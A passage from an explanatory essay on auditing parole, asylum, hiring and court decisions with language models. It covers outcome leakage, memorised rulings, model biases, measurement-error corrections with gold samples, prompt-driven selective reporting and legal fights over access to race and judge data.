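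The model scored nearly as well with only the giveaways as with the full set, and better than two legal experts, who read the same summaries and scored about 51. But removing the giveaways barely lowered its score. Watson and colleagues conclude that the model can find legitimate evidence without the shortcuts, though it may also have found giveaways that nobody had listed. On a sample of 30 phrases, the language model that drew up the list agreed with a law professor only 53 percent of the time, while the professor and a doctoral student agreed 73 percent of the time.

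The list probably also includes phrases that could have been written before the outcome was known. "Unauthorised deduction from" was a strong sign of a win, but an unauthorised deduction from wages is a type of claim, which the worker would have named at the start.

Removing inputs one at a time can miss leaks. If the first and last pages of a file both reveal the decision, removing either one leaves the model's accuracy unchanged, and the auditor may conclude that neither page matters. Testing each input on its own would expose both leaks.

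Masking replaces revealing words with a blank. Ovcharov (2026) tested it in *Multi-Legal-Bench* on court documents from five countries. One task was to classify Dutch documents as judgments or advisory opinions. A keyword search was right 96 percent of the time, because the type usually appears in the text. After masking, its accuracy fell to 51 percent, about the same as guessing. The accuracy of Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, fell from 99.8 to 52.3 percent.

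Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy hardly changed. The masked documents still named the office that issues all the advisory opinions, and a model could work out the answer from that. This task is much easier than predicting a decision, but it shows that masking can hide the answer from one model but not from a stronger one. An auditor who changes models therefore has to repeat the test.

Ovcharov also had nine models predict the outcomes of French cases from the facts, with the ruling removed. Always choosing the most common outcome was right 32 percent of the time. The keyword search did no better, and the best model was right 44 percent of the time.

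### Length, standard wording and the judge's name

A document's length or format can reveal the decision even without a telling phrase. In the two Honduran asylum cases, the grant was a one-page form and the refusal was a written opinion. A model could learn from enough files like these that long documents mean refusal.

Standard wording causes similar problems in parole transcripts. Bell and colleagues describe how a California commissioner announces the decision and the reasons at the end of the hearing, and after a refusal also decides how many years the candidate must wait for another one. If only the word "denied" were masked, the discussion of the next hearing would still reveal the refusal. Cutting everything from the announcement onwards is safer, though the questions of a commissioner who made up their mind early may still reveal the decision.

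Less obviously, including the judge's name in the record can hide level noise, the differences in how severe judges are on average. If an auditing model has learned that a particular judge refuses nearly everyone, it will predict that judge's refusals and won't flag them. Steffek (2026), in *AI-based Court Outcome Prediction*, reports that adding the type of decision and judges' past patterns to a model of UK tribunal cases raised its F1 by 5.1 points, to 65.2. More accurate predictions would help someone deciding whether to bring a claim, but an auditor should hide the judge's identity from the model and use it only afterwards, to compare the judges.

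A judge's writing style or court may identify them even if their name is removed. This could also affect Zambrano's French custody study, where each judge's model did better on that judge's own cases. He extracted the facts from the rulings, so the models may have partly learned how each judge describes a parent they will rule for.

### Cases the model has already seen

Deleting the decision from a file may not hide it from a model that saw the case or its outcome during training. This problem, called training leakage, is a risk with any published ruling. According to *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024), a model's accuracy on a sample can be trusted only if a text's selection for the sample tells us nothing about whether the model was trained on it, or at least nothing related to the model's accuracy.

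Suppose a model has seen half the rulings in an archive. It gets 5 percent of those wrong and 35 percent of the others, so its true error rate for the archive is 20 percent. An auditor tests it on well-known rulings, 90 percent of which it has seen, and finds an error rate of 8 percent (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 35). Writing t for whether the model has seen a ruling or not, the framework gives the bias as

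bias = average over the archive of [P(t | sampled) ÷ P(t) − 1] × error rate

The bracket is 0.9 ÷ 0.5 − 1 = 0.8 for the rulings it has seen and 0.1 ÷ 0.5 − 1 = −0.8 for the others. The bias is therefore ½ × 0.8 × 5 − ½ × 0.8 × 35 = −12 percentage points, the difference between 8 and 20. Ludwig and colleagues' condition is that this bias is zero.

A random sample from the archive meets the condition, because it would contain seen and unseen rulings in the right proportions. That is enough to measure accuracy across the archive, but not to conduct an audit. The model would still have memorized the outcomes of half the sampled cases, and its outputs could match those decisions for that reason alone. It would also get 35 percent of new cases wrong, not 20.

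Ludwig and colleagues looked for training leakage in 10,000 descriptions of bills introduced in the US Congress. GPT-4o predicted whether each bill would pass the House with 91.2 percent accuracy, slightly below the 92.6 percent it would have scored by always answering "no", since only 7.4 percent passed. They found better evidence of leakage by giving the model the first half of each description and asking for the rest, which it reproduced exactly for 344 bills. Some descriptions are formulaic enough to guess, but probably not that many. Telling the model to ignore anything after the bill's introduction reduced the number only to 330, so such an instruction does little to prevent leakage.

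The evidence from legal cases is mixed:

- *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports that models had memorised European Court of Human Rights cases, especially much-discussed ones. The study used 30 recent cases to reduce the problem.
- *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a model "predicting" the 2018 appeal ruling in a case against the Social Security Administration with complete confidence, when every claim in its reasoning described the court's actual decision. Legal cases had the least leakage of this kind on average among the tasks it tested.
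- *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) asked models which of five legal statements a cited American case supported. Given only the citation, a model called pplx-decider chose correctly 71 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance. But with the whole passage to read, replacing the real case names with invented ones lowered its accuracy only from 90.1 to 89.4 percent.

The last result suggests that a model can have memorized a case without needing that memory to answer. The model may still recognize the case, because a distinctive set of facts can identify it even under a false name. It can also be unclear what to mask, as Ludwig and colleagues found with the bills.

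A better safeguard is to use a model whose weights were published before the decisions were made. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and once they are fixed the model can't learn about later cases. This rules out commercial models whose weights are secret, and any set-up that lets the model search the web for the ruling. It also rules out using a new model to audit old decisions.

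Comparing a model's accuracy on cases from before and after its training can reveal memorisation, but accuracy may also differ because the cases have changed. All nine of Ovcharov's models were 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points less accurate on decisions from 2025 onwards than on those up to 2023. Two had definitely finished training before 2025, and their accuracy fell by 2.1 and 2.4 points, within the range of the other seven. Memorisation is therefore an unlikely explanation for the drop, though most of the tasks, such as naming the type of court, wouldn't have required much of it.

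Files that have stayed private are also safe from training leakage, so the loan and recruitment records that researchers struggle to obtain are less prone to it than California's public transcripts. An auditor who sends such records to a commercial model should make sure that the provider won't train on them.

Medvedeva and McBride recommend collecting the documents in pending cases and waiting for the rulings. If the auditor also records the model's answers before the rulings, neither the files nor the model's training data can contain the outcome. The wait could take years at the European Court of Human Rights, and this method can't be used to audit decisions already made.

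### What the decision-maker knew

Restricting a model to early documents prevents many leaks but leaves it with less information than the decision-maker had. Medvedeva and McBride point out that facts often emerge during a case. Each side revises its account in response to the other, and witnesses may change theirs at the hearing. *Claim my Case* adds that judges rule on the legal claims lawyers bring, not on the facts alone. Lawyers for the two Honduran women relied on different grounds for asylum, so a model that read only about the threats would have missed part of what each judge had to decide.

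Some information never reaches the file. A commissioner can see whether a candidate seems evasive or just nervous, and may have read a confidential report that an outside auditor can't obtain. Two cases with identical files may therefore have looked different to the person deciding them.

Suppose 1,000 parole candidates have identical public files, but confidential reports contain credible evidence that 200 of them recently threatened someone. Every commissioner refuses those 200 and releases the rest, so the board is perfectly consistent. A model that reads only the public files will predict parole for everyone, since 80 percent get it, and flag all 200 refusals. If the auditor scores a grant as 1 and a refusal as 0 and treats all variation among identical files as noise, they will calculate noise² as 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, when it is actually zero.

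### How random assignment helps

Suppose the board assigns the 1,000 cases at random to two commissioners, X and Y, with 500 each. Each should get about 100 of the candidates with damaging reports. If both follow the same rule, each will refuse about 100 people.

If Commissioner X refuses 100 candidates and Commissioner Y refuses 200, the confidential reports can't explain the difference, because Y's candidates had about as many reports as X's. Y must have refused at least 100 or so people whom X would have released. The auditor can work this out without reading the reports, and can likewise compare how often a model flags each commissioner's decisions, even if many of the individual flags are false alarms.

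Demeanour is more complicated, because the commissioner can affect it. A candidate who would stay calm under patient questioning may become defensive under hostile questioning. When cases are assigned at random, the resulting difference counts as the commissioner's effect. That seems right for an audit, since the candidate's chances did depend on who held the hearing.

Random assignment can't show which 100 of Y's 200 refusals X would have reversed. Someone with access to the confidential reports has to review the cases to find out. If the board can't allow this for every flag, reviewing a random sample would at least show how many flags the reports explain. Where a hearing was recorded, the reviewer can also listen for what the transcript leaves out.

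Institutions could make future audits easier by having decision-makers note anything they relied on that isn't in the file. They should write the note before they learn that anyone has questioned the decision, because a commissioner asked to explain a flagged refusal could say that the candidate seemed evasive even if that played no part in the decision.

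## The auditing model's own biases and errors, and how to correct for them

The auditing model may misread even a complete record that doesn't reveal the decision. It can be biased in its verdicts, such as by recommending longer sentences for one group, or in the facts it extracts, such as by overlooking that group's expressions of remorse. Auditors have to test for these separately. People can check the extracted facts against a transcript, but usually nobody knows how long a sentence should be. Researchers therefore test verdicts by changing a detail that should make no difference and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

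### Bias in the model's verdicts

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) used this method on Chinese criminal cases. They took 1,100 court documents and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online, which produced 177,100 versions of the facts. They left out crimes where the detail could matter legally, as a defendant's occupation could in a bribery case. They then had sixteen models generate sentences. They compared versions of the same case, so differences in seriousness can't explain the results.

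With the models' randomness at its lowest setting, changing a detail altered the sentence in more than 15 percent of documents on average. Some of these changes may be random, since a model can answer the same question differently even at that setting. To find bias, Hu and colleagues looked for changes that leaned in one direction. They tested 96 altered details per model, of which about ten would look significant by chance at the looser of their two thresholds. For 14 of the 15 models tested at this setting, the number of significant results was higher than chance would explain. This shows that the biases exist but doesn't measure how large they are.

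Models that treated men and women differently were generally more lenient with women, and those that distinguished between rural and urban household registration tended to be harsher on rural defendants. Earlier research had found both patterns in human decisions. Models whose sentences were closer to the real ones also tended to be more biased. This is a problem for auditing because a model that shares a court's bias won't flag the sentences affected by that bias.

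*LLMs on Trial* appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026, but most of the models it tested were small or mid-sized and did not reason before answering. The sentences they gave differed from the real ones by more than five years on average, so the models would have been poor second readers even without the bias. Newer models in the sample were no fairer than older ones.

Hiring experiments suggest that the direction of bias can change between generations of models. According to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), Wilson and Caliskan found in 2024 that language models screening résumés reproduced many of the race and gender disparities of earlier hiring software. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to recent ones, on 24,024 pairs of applications each, and found that racial bias had reversed between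 model generations. Only one model favoured names associated with white people, and it also favoured men's names. Models that favoured names associated with Black people tended to favour women's names.

Two audits of the same employer could reach opposite conclusions if they use models with opposite biases. Suppose a recruiter invites 30 percent of Black applicants and 30 percent of equally qualified white applicants to interview. A model that would invite 34 percent of the Black applicants and 30 percent of the white ones makes the recruiter look biased against Black applicants. A model with the opposite bias makes the recruiter look biased against white applicants.

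The model's bias may also depend on how much information the file contains. In the mortgage experiment in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), language models recommended interest rates for imaginary applicants who were identical except for their stated race. The gaps between races were generally smaller and less frequent when the prompt included more financial details, such as the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. Auditors should be especially careful with files that contain few details. They can also remove names and any mention of race before the model reads the record, unless they are legally relevant.

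### Dialect

Removing names does not hide a person's dialect. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 versions of older models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with short texts in African American English or standard American English. No text mentioned the speaker's race, and in some tests the texts in the two dialects had the same meaning.

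The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal cases, they were more likely to convict these speakers and more likely to sentence those who had committed murder to death. Yet when researchers asked directly about African Americans, the qualities that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 most strongly associated with them were all positive. Training on human feedback had improved what the models said openly but not how they responded to dialect.

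These models are several generations old, and current ones may do better. But the reversal Gao and colleagues found with names doesn't prove they do, because GPT-4 also looked favourable to African Americans until the test used dialect.

Dialect bias could distort parole audits in which a model rates remorse or coherence from a candidate's exact words. To measure it, an auditor could have a linguist rewrite a sample of candidates' answers in standard English without changing their meaning, then have the model rate both versions. Any average difference between the ratings would be due to the dialect.

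### Answers that change with the wording

Models can also change their answers when a question is reworded, even when the facts of the case stay the same. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, gave 15 models 138 imaginary insurance disputes that depended on the meaning of an ordinary word, such as whether a satnav counts as a car "accessory". They phrased each question in nine ways, such as by asking "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", or by asking whether the model disagreed that the customer was covered. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same judgment under all nine wordings.

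That is a demanding test, because older models often made mistakes with negatives. GPT-4 was the most consistent, giving the same judgment for at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 of the 138 disputes. None of the models reasoned before answering, so current ones are probably more consistent. An auditor can still easily measure the problem by asking each question in several ways and having a person read the cases where the answers differ. This won't catch a mistake that the model makes under every wording.

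A model's decision can also depend on how well each side is argued. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had four models write arguments for each side of 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed. Another 20 model set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, then decided who should win. Each advocate was assigned a side at random, so it would have won about half the time before a judge that ignored the quality of the arguments.

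The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63 and just over 90 percent of the time, depending on the judge. For the three models just named, the range was about 66 to 79 percent. A good judge should respond to a good argument, and Suttle and Lillis point out that a model may look hard to persuade only because it can't tell strong arguments from weak ones. For most judges, the gaps between advocates hardly narrowed when the advocates could see the arguments from the real case, which suggests that presentation mattered as well as content.

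The file a model audits reflects the skill of the candidate's lawyer. Hong found that private lawyers represented white parole candidates more often than Black ones. If private lawyers also argue better, a model rereading the files would favour white candidates on average and flag more of the decisions to refuse them parole, even if it had no racial bias.

### How spelling errors can look like bias

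Some audits ask a model to look for bias directly, for example in a commissioner's questions. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that typing errors can distort the result. Four models judged 3,822 answers to questions that invite a stereotype, each before and after a program misspelled about 30 percent of the answer's words. One question describes two employees working a double shift, one of whom is exhausted by noon, and asks which of them lacked stamina. An answer is neutral if it favours neither person.

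| Model | Neutral before, biased after | Biased before, neutral after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

Ryu and colleagues suggest that a model has to follow a whole answer to see that the answer is neutral, but can judge it biased from one surviving fragment. The effect is very strong in the weakest model and nearly absent in GPT-5.4. The errors were artificial, however, and the researchers did not check whether the models had judged the clean answers correctly.

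Suppose an auditor uses a model to look for biased questioning in 1,000 hearings at each of two prisons, and every hearing is fair. One prison supplies clean transcripts and the other supplies scans full of misspelled words. The typing errors changed Llama-3.1-8B's label on roughly 11 percent of the answers it had called neutral. At that rate, the model would wrongly flag about 110 more hearings as biased at the second prison. At GPT-5.4's rate, it would wrongly flag about 16 more. If the poor scans came mostly from one group's files, the false difference would appear between groups instead of prisons.

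### How uneven errors create a false gap

Differential measurement error, which affects one group more than another, can make groups appear to differ when they don't. For example, if candidates in groups A and B both express remorse in half of their hearings, but the model recognises it less often in group B, perhaps because of dialect, group B will appear to express remorse less often.

| | Group A | Group B |
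|---|---|---|
| Hearings with remorse | 50% | 50% |
| Share of these that the model detects | 90% | 70% |
| Share of other hearings where it reports remorse by mistake | 5% | 5% |
| Hearings where the model reports remorse | 47.5% | 37.5% |

The figure for group B is half of 70 percent plus half of 5 percent, or 37.5 percent. The model reports a gap of ten percentage points when the true gap is zero, although it labels 87.5 percent of hearings correctly. Reading more hearings would not remove this error. With 10,000 hearings in each group, the standard calculation gives the gap a margin of error of only 1.4 points, so the false gap looks well established.

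Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, ran a simulation with labels that were 90 percent accurate. A 95 percent confidence interval should contain the true value 95 percent of the time, but the simulation's intervals contained it only 40 percent of the time because the calculation treated every label as correct.

### Correcting the gap with a gold sample

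The remedy is a gold sample, a random sample of records that people label carefully. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine these human labels with the model's. Let f be the model's label for a record and y the human label, with 1 for remorse and 0 for none. The model labels all N records, and people label the n records in the gold sample.

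corrected average = average of f over all N records + average of (y − f) over the gold sample

The second term estimates how far the model's average is from the truth. In the example, suppose people label 400 hearings from each group. The table shows what a typical sample would contain.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Remorse that the model missed (y − f = 1) | 20 | 60 |
| Remorse that the model reported by mistake (y − f = −1) | 10 | 10 |
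| Hearings labelled correctly (y − f = 0) | 370 | 330 |
| Average of (y − f) | +2.5 points | +12.5 points |

Adding these corrections to 47.5 and 37.5 percent gives 50 percent for both groups, and the false gap disappears. The auditor has to calculate the correction separately for each group, because a single correction would add 7.5 points to both figures and leave the gap at ten points.

The uncertainty of the corrected average has two parts:

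variance ≈ Var(f) ÷ N + Var(y − f) ÷ n

The first part is tiny when the model has read thousands of records. The second depends on the size of the gold sample and how much the model's errors vary. For group B, Var(f) is 0.375 × 0.625 = 0.234. In the gold sample, y − f is 1 in 15 percent of hearings and −1 in 2.5 percent, so its variance is 0.175 − 0.125² = 0.159. The variance of the corrected average is therefore 0.234 ÷ 10,000 + 0.159 ÷ 400 = 0.00042. The square root is about 2.05 points, which multiplied by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of error of 4.0 points. The next table compares the methods, using the same calculation for group A.

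| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | 47.5% ± 1.0 | 37.5% ± 0.9 | 10 ± 1.4 |
| Gold sample only | 50% ± 4.9 | 50% ± 4.9 | 0 ± 6.9 |
| Model corrected by gold sample | 50% ± 2.8 | 50% ± 4.0 | 0 ± 4.9 |

Without the model, people would have to label about 790 hearings in each group, nearly twice as many, to measure the gap as precisely as the corrected estimate does. But if the model is poor enough that y − f varies more than y itself, adding its labels makes the estimate less precise than using the gold sample alone.

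The method makes no assumption about why the model errs, but it requires correct human labels and a gold sample drawn at random from the same kind of records. A sample of recent hearings can't correct errors in old ones if the transcripts have changed. The auditor also has to settle on the model and its instructions before using the gold sample. If they revise the instructions until the model matches the human labels on those 800 hearings, it will probably make more mistakes on the rest than on those 800, and the correction will be too small. Developing the instructions on a separate set of labelled hearings avoids this.

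### Uneven samples and regressions

A simple random sample is wasteful if the cases that matter most are rare. Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning, allows the auditor to label some kinds of record more often than others, provided that every record has a known chance of selection above zero. It gives each record a corrected label:

corrected label = g + (y − g) ÷ π if a person labelled the record, and g if not

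Here π is the record's chance of selection, and g predicts the human label from the model's label and other facts about the case. Statistical software fits g using other records in the gold sample.

The simplest version uses the model's own label as g. In the remorse example, people labelled 400 of 10,000 hearings in each group, so π is 0.04 and each labelled hearing stands for 25. A hearing where the model missed the remorse gets a corrected label of 0 + 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25, and one where it reported remorse by mistake gets 1 − 1 ÷ 0.04 = −24. These labels are meaningless for single hearings, but their average is right. In group B, the 60 misses and 10 false reports add (60 − 10) × 25 = 1,250 to the total, which raises the estimated remorse rate by 12.5 percentage points.

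The auditor could instead label 10 percent of refusals and 2 percent of grants. Each labeled refusal would then represent 10 refusals, and each labeled grant would represent 50 grants. But if the auditor left out every hearing that used an interpreter, the sample would not show how the model handles interpreted speech.

An auditor can use these corrected labels as the outcome of a regression, for example to test whether candidates express less remorse before certain commissioners. In many audits, though, remorse is a control variable in a regression that predicts parole, which the basic method doesn't cover. A newer approach, predict-then-debias, handles this case by running the regression three times. Suppose a board's prejudice lowers Black candidates' chances by 7.4 percentage points, as in the earlier example of a control that carries bias.

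| Regression | Estimated effect of race |
|---|---|
| All records, with the model's remorse ratings | −3.7 |
| Gold sample, with the model's ratings | −3.5 |
| Gold sample, with human ratings | −7.2 |

In the gold sample, replacing the model's ratings with human ones lowers the estimate by 3.7 points. Lowering the estimate for all records by the same amount gives −7.4 points, which is the true effect.

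### How well the corrections work

These methods are reliable in large samples, but gold samples are often small. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared them on four sets of short texts that experts had fully labelled. On average, both prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning came closer than a gold sample alone to the result from the full set of expert labels. Design-based supervised learning was usually better, but on one dataset, about misinformation, it did worse than the gold sample alone. With fewer than about 200 expert labels, the corrections became unstable.

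Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found these corrections less useful in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science and checked whether each analysis reached the same conclusion as one based on human labels. The corrections greatly reduced false findings, but they missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than simply mixing human and model labels did. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model gave the fewest wrong conclusions.

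The two studies can be reconciled because they used different measures. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured how close each estimate came to the correct value, while Baumann and colleagues checked whether it fell on the correct side of a significance threshold. A corrected estimate can be closer on average and still have too wide a margin of error to confirm a small difference. An auditor who corrects the model with 100 labels and finds no significant racial gap therefore has only weak evidence that the board treats the groups equally.

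### When the human labels are wrong

The correction replaces the model's errors with those of the people who labelled the gold sample. Suppose people express remorse in half of each group's hearings, but the labellers, who are former commissioners, recognise all of the remorse in group A and only 80 percent of it in group B. They will report remorse in 50 percent of group A's hearings and 40 percent of group B's, and the corrected figures will match theirs. The false ten-point gap remains, and it now appears to have human confirmation. More labels from the same people won't reveal the mistake.

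Auditors can reduce this risk by recruiting some labellers from outside the institution, including people familiar with the candidates' dialects, and by hiding the outcome and the model's answer from them. They can then compare the outsiders' labels with the insiders' within each group. If former commissioners find less remorse in group B than outsiders do, but the same amount in group A, the two sets of labellers are probably using different standards, and auditors have to find out why before correcting anything.

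Labellers also disagree for ordinary reasons, such as a vague definition. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) proposes an inexpensive way to handle this. Two people label every record in the gold sample, and an expert reviews some of their labels. The expert should look at a random share of the records where the two agreed as well as those where they didn't, because both labellers can make the same mistake.

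Suppose two labellers agree on 340 of 400 hearings. The expert reviews all 60 disagreements and a random 34 of the agreements, so each reviewed agreement represents ten. If the expert overturns three of those 34, about 30 of the 340 agreed labels are probably wrong. The method uses the expert's reviews to correct the labellers, then uses the labellers to correct the model. In tests on artificial data and on comments from Wikipedia discussions, it reduced the typical error by 10 to 17 percent compared with using only the expert's labels.

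Chew and Williams say that this recovers the label the expert would have given under the agreed rules, which may not be the true one. If the rules adopt the parole board's demanding definition of remorse, the corrected figures will measure that kind of remorse. Agreement between human labellers doesn't guarantee that the model's labels are reliable either. Baumann and colleagues found no significant relationship between how well people agreed on a task and how often models' labels led to wrong conclusions.

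### Choosing the model that gives the desired answer

An auditor can usually choose among many reasonable models and ways of writing the instructions. Suppose a model is tested with three versions of the instructions. With each version, it falsely reports remorse in 5 percent of the hearings that contain none, but the rate at which it detects real remorse differs between versions.

| Instructions | Detected in group A | Detected in group B | Overall accuracy | Reported gap (A − B) |
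|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 90% | 70% | 87.5% | +10 points |
| Version 2 | 80% | 80% | 87.5% | 0 |
| Version 3 | 70% | 90% | 87.5% | −10 points |

An auditor who wants to show that group B is less remorseful can use version 1, report its accuracy truthfully and never mention the other versions.

Baumann and colleagues measured how much the choice of model and prompt can change a finding, using 18 models, up to GPT-4o, and at least five prompts for each task. Where the human labels showed no significant difference between groups, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in 94.4 percent of cases. With only the seven best models, the figure was still about 70 percent. Where the human labels did show a significant difference, some combination reversed its direction in 68 percent of cases. Some of the differences found only by the models may have been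 real but too small for the human-labelled data to confirm, but that can't explain the reversals.

Honest researchers can also reach wrong conclusions. Even with the best models, a reasonable choice of prompt led to the wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time. Errors were most common when a result was close to the threshold for significance.

A gold sample makes manipulation harder, because using it to correct the three versions above would bring the gap in each to about zero. But the corrected results would still differ slightly by chance, and the auditor could report whichever suited them. They could also try different time periods, control variables and definitions of remorse.

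### Fixing the analysis in advance

Scientists usually guard against selective reporting by preregistering their studies, which means publishing the question and method before collecting the data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues for extending this practice to work with AI, where researchers routinely try many models and prompts but report only a few. An auditor would register the model and its version, the exact instructions, the rules for the gold sample and the statistical test.

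Preregistration is a weak safeguard when the records and the model already exist, because an auditor can run 50 versions of the instructions in private, pick one and register it the next day. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the analysis first and running it on the next suitable model to be released, so that nobody can tune the instructions to that model before registering them.

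One study tested whether repeating an analysis on the next model released can expose false results. It used two questions with known answers. The first was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none, and the second was how often people ate less on the second of two days, which should be about half the time. The study tried 11 set-ups on 20 models and looked for any that gave a false result. On the next model, the false result did not reappear in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the food diaries. The average wait for a new model was about two weeks.

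For the food diary result, a set-up counted as giving a false result if the model chose the second day at least 53 times out of 100, a threshold coin tosses would reach about 31 percent of the time. The false results reappeared in 27 percent of cases, so choosing a set-up that had worked before gave almost no advantage on the next model. The method is designed to choose set-ups this way, but that doesn't make a result that chance could easily produce more convincing.

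For audits of published rulings, the proposal also conflicts with the safeguard against training leakage, because it requires a model newer than the analysis plan, while the safeguard requires one older than the decisions. The proposal suits private files better. For published rulings, an independent custodian could withhold a random half of the records, and their gold labels, until the auditor has registered the method.

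An auditor can also run every defensible version of the analysis and publish the range of results, which researchers call a multiverse analysis. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) explains why a single analysis can mislead even without manipulation. In a 2022 project by Breznau and colleagues, many teams tested the same question, and the choices the organisers could identify explained only about 5 percent of the variation in results. If a racial gap appears under nearly every combination of model, wording and controls, it is unlikely to result from any one of those choices.

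But Thomas and colleagues point out that someone still decides which versions to include. The versions may also share an error. If every model misses remorse in group B, they will all produce the same false gap, and only the gold sample can reveal it.

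## Who may run an audit, challenge it and answer for it

An auditor can't look for a racial gap without data on race, and the institution under audit usually holds that data. California's parole transcripts are public, but the corrections department kept records of the candidates' race separately. Hong and her colleagues spent about two years trying to get those records.

### The lawsuit over race data

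The researchers asked for the race and ethnicity of parole candidates in September 2018, according to EFF, the digital rights group that represented them in court. The department replied that the state's public records law didn't cover this information. It moved the request into a research review, where officials could refuse it at their discretion, and the request stayed there for nearly a year. EFF says the head of the parole board then declined to support it because a member of the team had published research critical of the parole process. That member was presumably the law professor Kristen Bell. Her 2019 study of more than 400 transcripts had found that Black candidates had worse odds of parole, according to the University of Oregon's *UO law prof on quest to root out injustices in parole decisions*.

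The researchers sued in 2020. Courthouse News reported that under California law, a court must weigh a privacy objection against the public's interest in the data. The department argued that it was protecting prisoners' privacy, and that race was part of a person's criminal record information, which is exempt from disclosure. EFF replied that race is a demographic fact and has nothing to do with anyone's criminal record. The judge agreed with EFF and found a "weighty public interest" in knowing whether racial bias affects parole. The judge ordered the department to release the data, and the department did not appeal.

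Privacy was a weak argument here, although it is a fair concern in many audits. The department was already releasing transcripts that described candidates' childhoods, crimes and conduct in prison, while withholding a fact that anyone would need to test the decisions for racial bias.

### Researchers who depend on the agency

Hong adds that an official asked the team to drop the researcher who had found racial disparities and suggested the board's General Counsel as a replacement. The team refused. Hong calls this danger "researcher capture", by analogy with regulators who grow too close to the industry they oversee. An agency can release only selected data, insist on approving a paper before publication, or hint that access will end if the findings are critical. Few researchers can afford a lawsuit, so many have a reason to choose a friendlier agency or ask less critical questions.

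Selective access can distort the findings of a whole field even if every published study is honest. Suppose 10 of 20 parole boards have a large racial gap. Two of those ten give researchers access, as do eight of the other ten. The published audits would cover ten boards and find a large gap at two of them, or 20 percent, when the true figure is 50 percent. This is similar to the selective labels problem, in which a lender observes repayment only for the borrowers it approved.

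Hong's main remedy is a legal right to the data. Many places don't have one, and Georgia classifies the information its parole board keeps as "confidential state secrets". California has created a commission on its penal code that can require state agencies to hand over information. Hong suggests that researchers publish an agency's refusals, so that secrecy does some harm to its reputation, and that university ethics boards check research plans for signs of capture.

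The ethics check is probably the weakest of these measures, because the boards review a plan before work begins and an agency may apply pressure only when it sees an unwelcome result. A written agreement would help more if it gave the agency a few weeks to point out factual errors but no power to delay or veto publication.

### France's ban on comparing judges

French courts generally leave judges' names in the decisions they publish online, but anyone who uses those names to compare judges commits a crime. The ban began as *Amendement n° 1425* (Terlier, Forteza and colleagues, 2018), which deputies from the governing party added to a justice bill, and it became law in 2019. It forbids reusing the identities of judges or court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their professional conduct. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine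 of €300,000. Because the effect alone is enough, a researcher studying custody law could be at risk for publishing a table that happens to let readers compare judges.

Terlier and colleagues wanted to prevent rankings that would show one judge as harsher than another, or as more likely to side with women. An official report before the reform had raised related worries that people might try to choose their judge or campaign against individual judges, and that the public might come to believe that results depend on the judge instead of the law. *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33* (pommedeterresautee) recounts these worries. The blogger who wrote it worked on SupraLegem, an earlier French project to analyse court decisions.

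These concerns are reasonable. Judges' figures vary by chance, and a newspaper's list of the ten harshest judges would probably include some who had been given more serious cases. But the ban covers both crude rankings and careful studies that use random assignment. If results depend on the judge, the ban doesn't fix that, and it stops the public from finding out how large the problem is. The Canadian lawyer who used Rehaag's research to get a judge to step aside could have faced prosecution for preparing similar figures in France.

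The blogger argued that judges' names added nothing to his kind of analysis. That may be true of research on how courts interpret a law, but an audit of level noise requires knowing which decisions came from the same judge. A random code for each judge would be enough. The ban applies to identity data, so a court that replaced the names with codes before releasing its decisions might make such audits possible without exposing anyone. Studies like Zambrano's, which trained separate models for 13 French judges, may depend on this distinction between names and codes.

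In March 2026 the French government proposed going further and removing the names of judges, prosecutors and clerks from published decisions. The plan was in Article 10 of a criminal justice bill, the Sénat's *Projet de loi sur la justice criminelle et le respect des victimes* (2026). Deputies from several parties opposed it:

- K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement n° 26*, argued that wealthy private firms could rebuild the missing information in their own databases, while independent researchers and ordinary citizens could not.
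- Houlié (2026), in *Amendement n° 6*, argued that decisions would be harder to understand without the names, and that the change could weaken the rights of the defence.
- The Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 340* cites the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which gives society the right to hold every public official to account. It accepts anonymity only as an exception, for reasons of safety.

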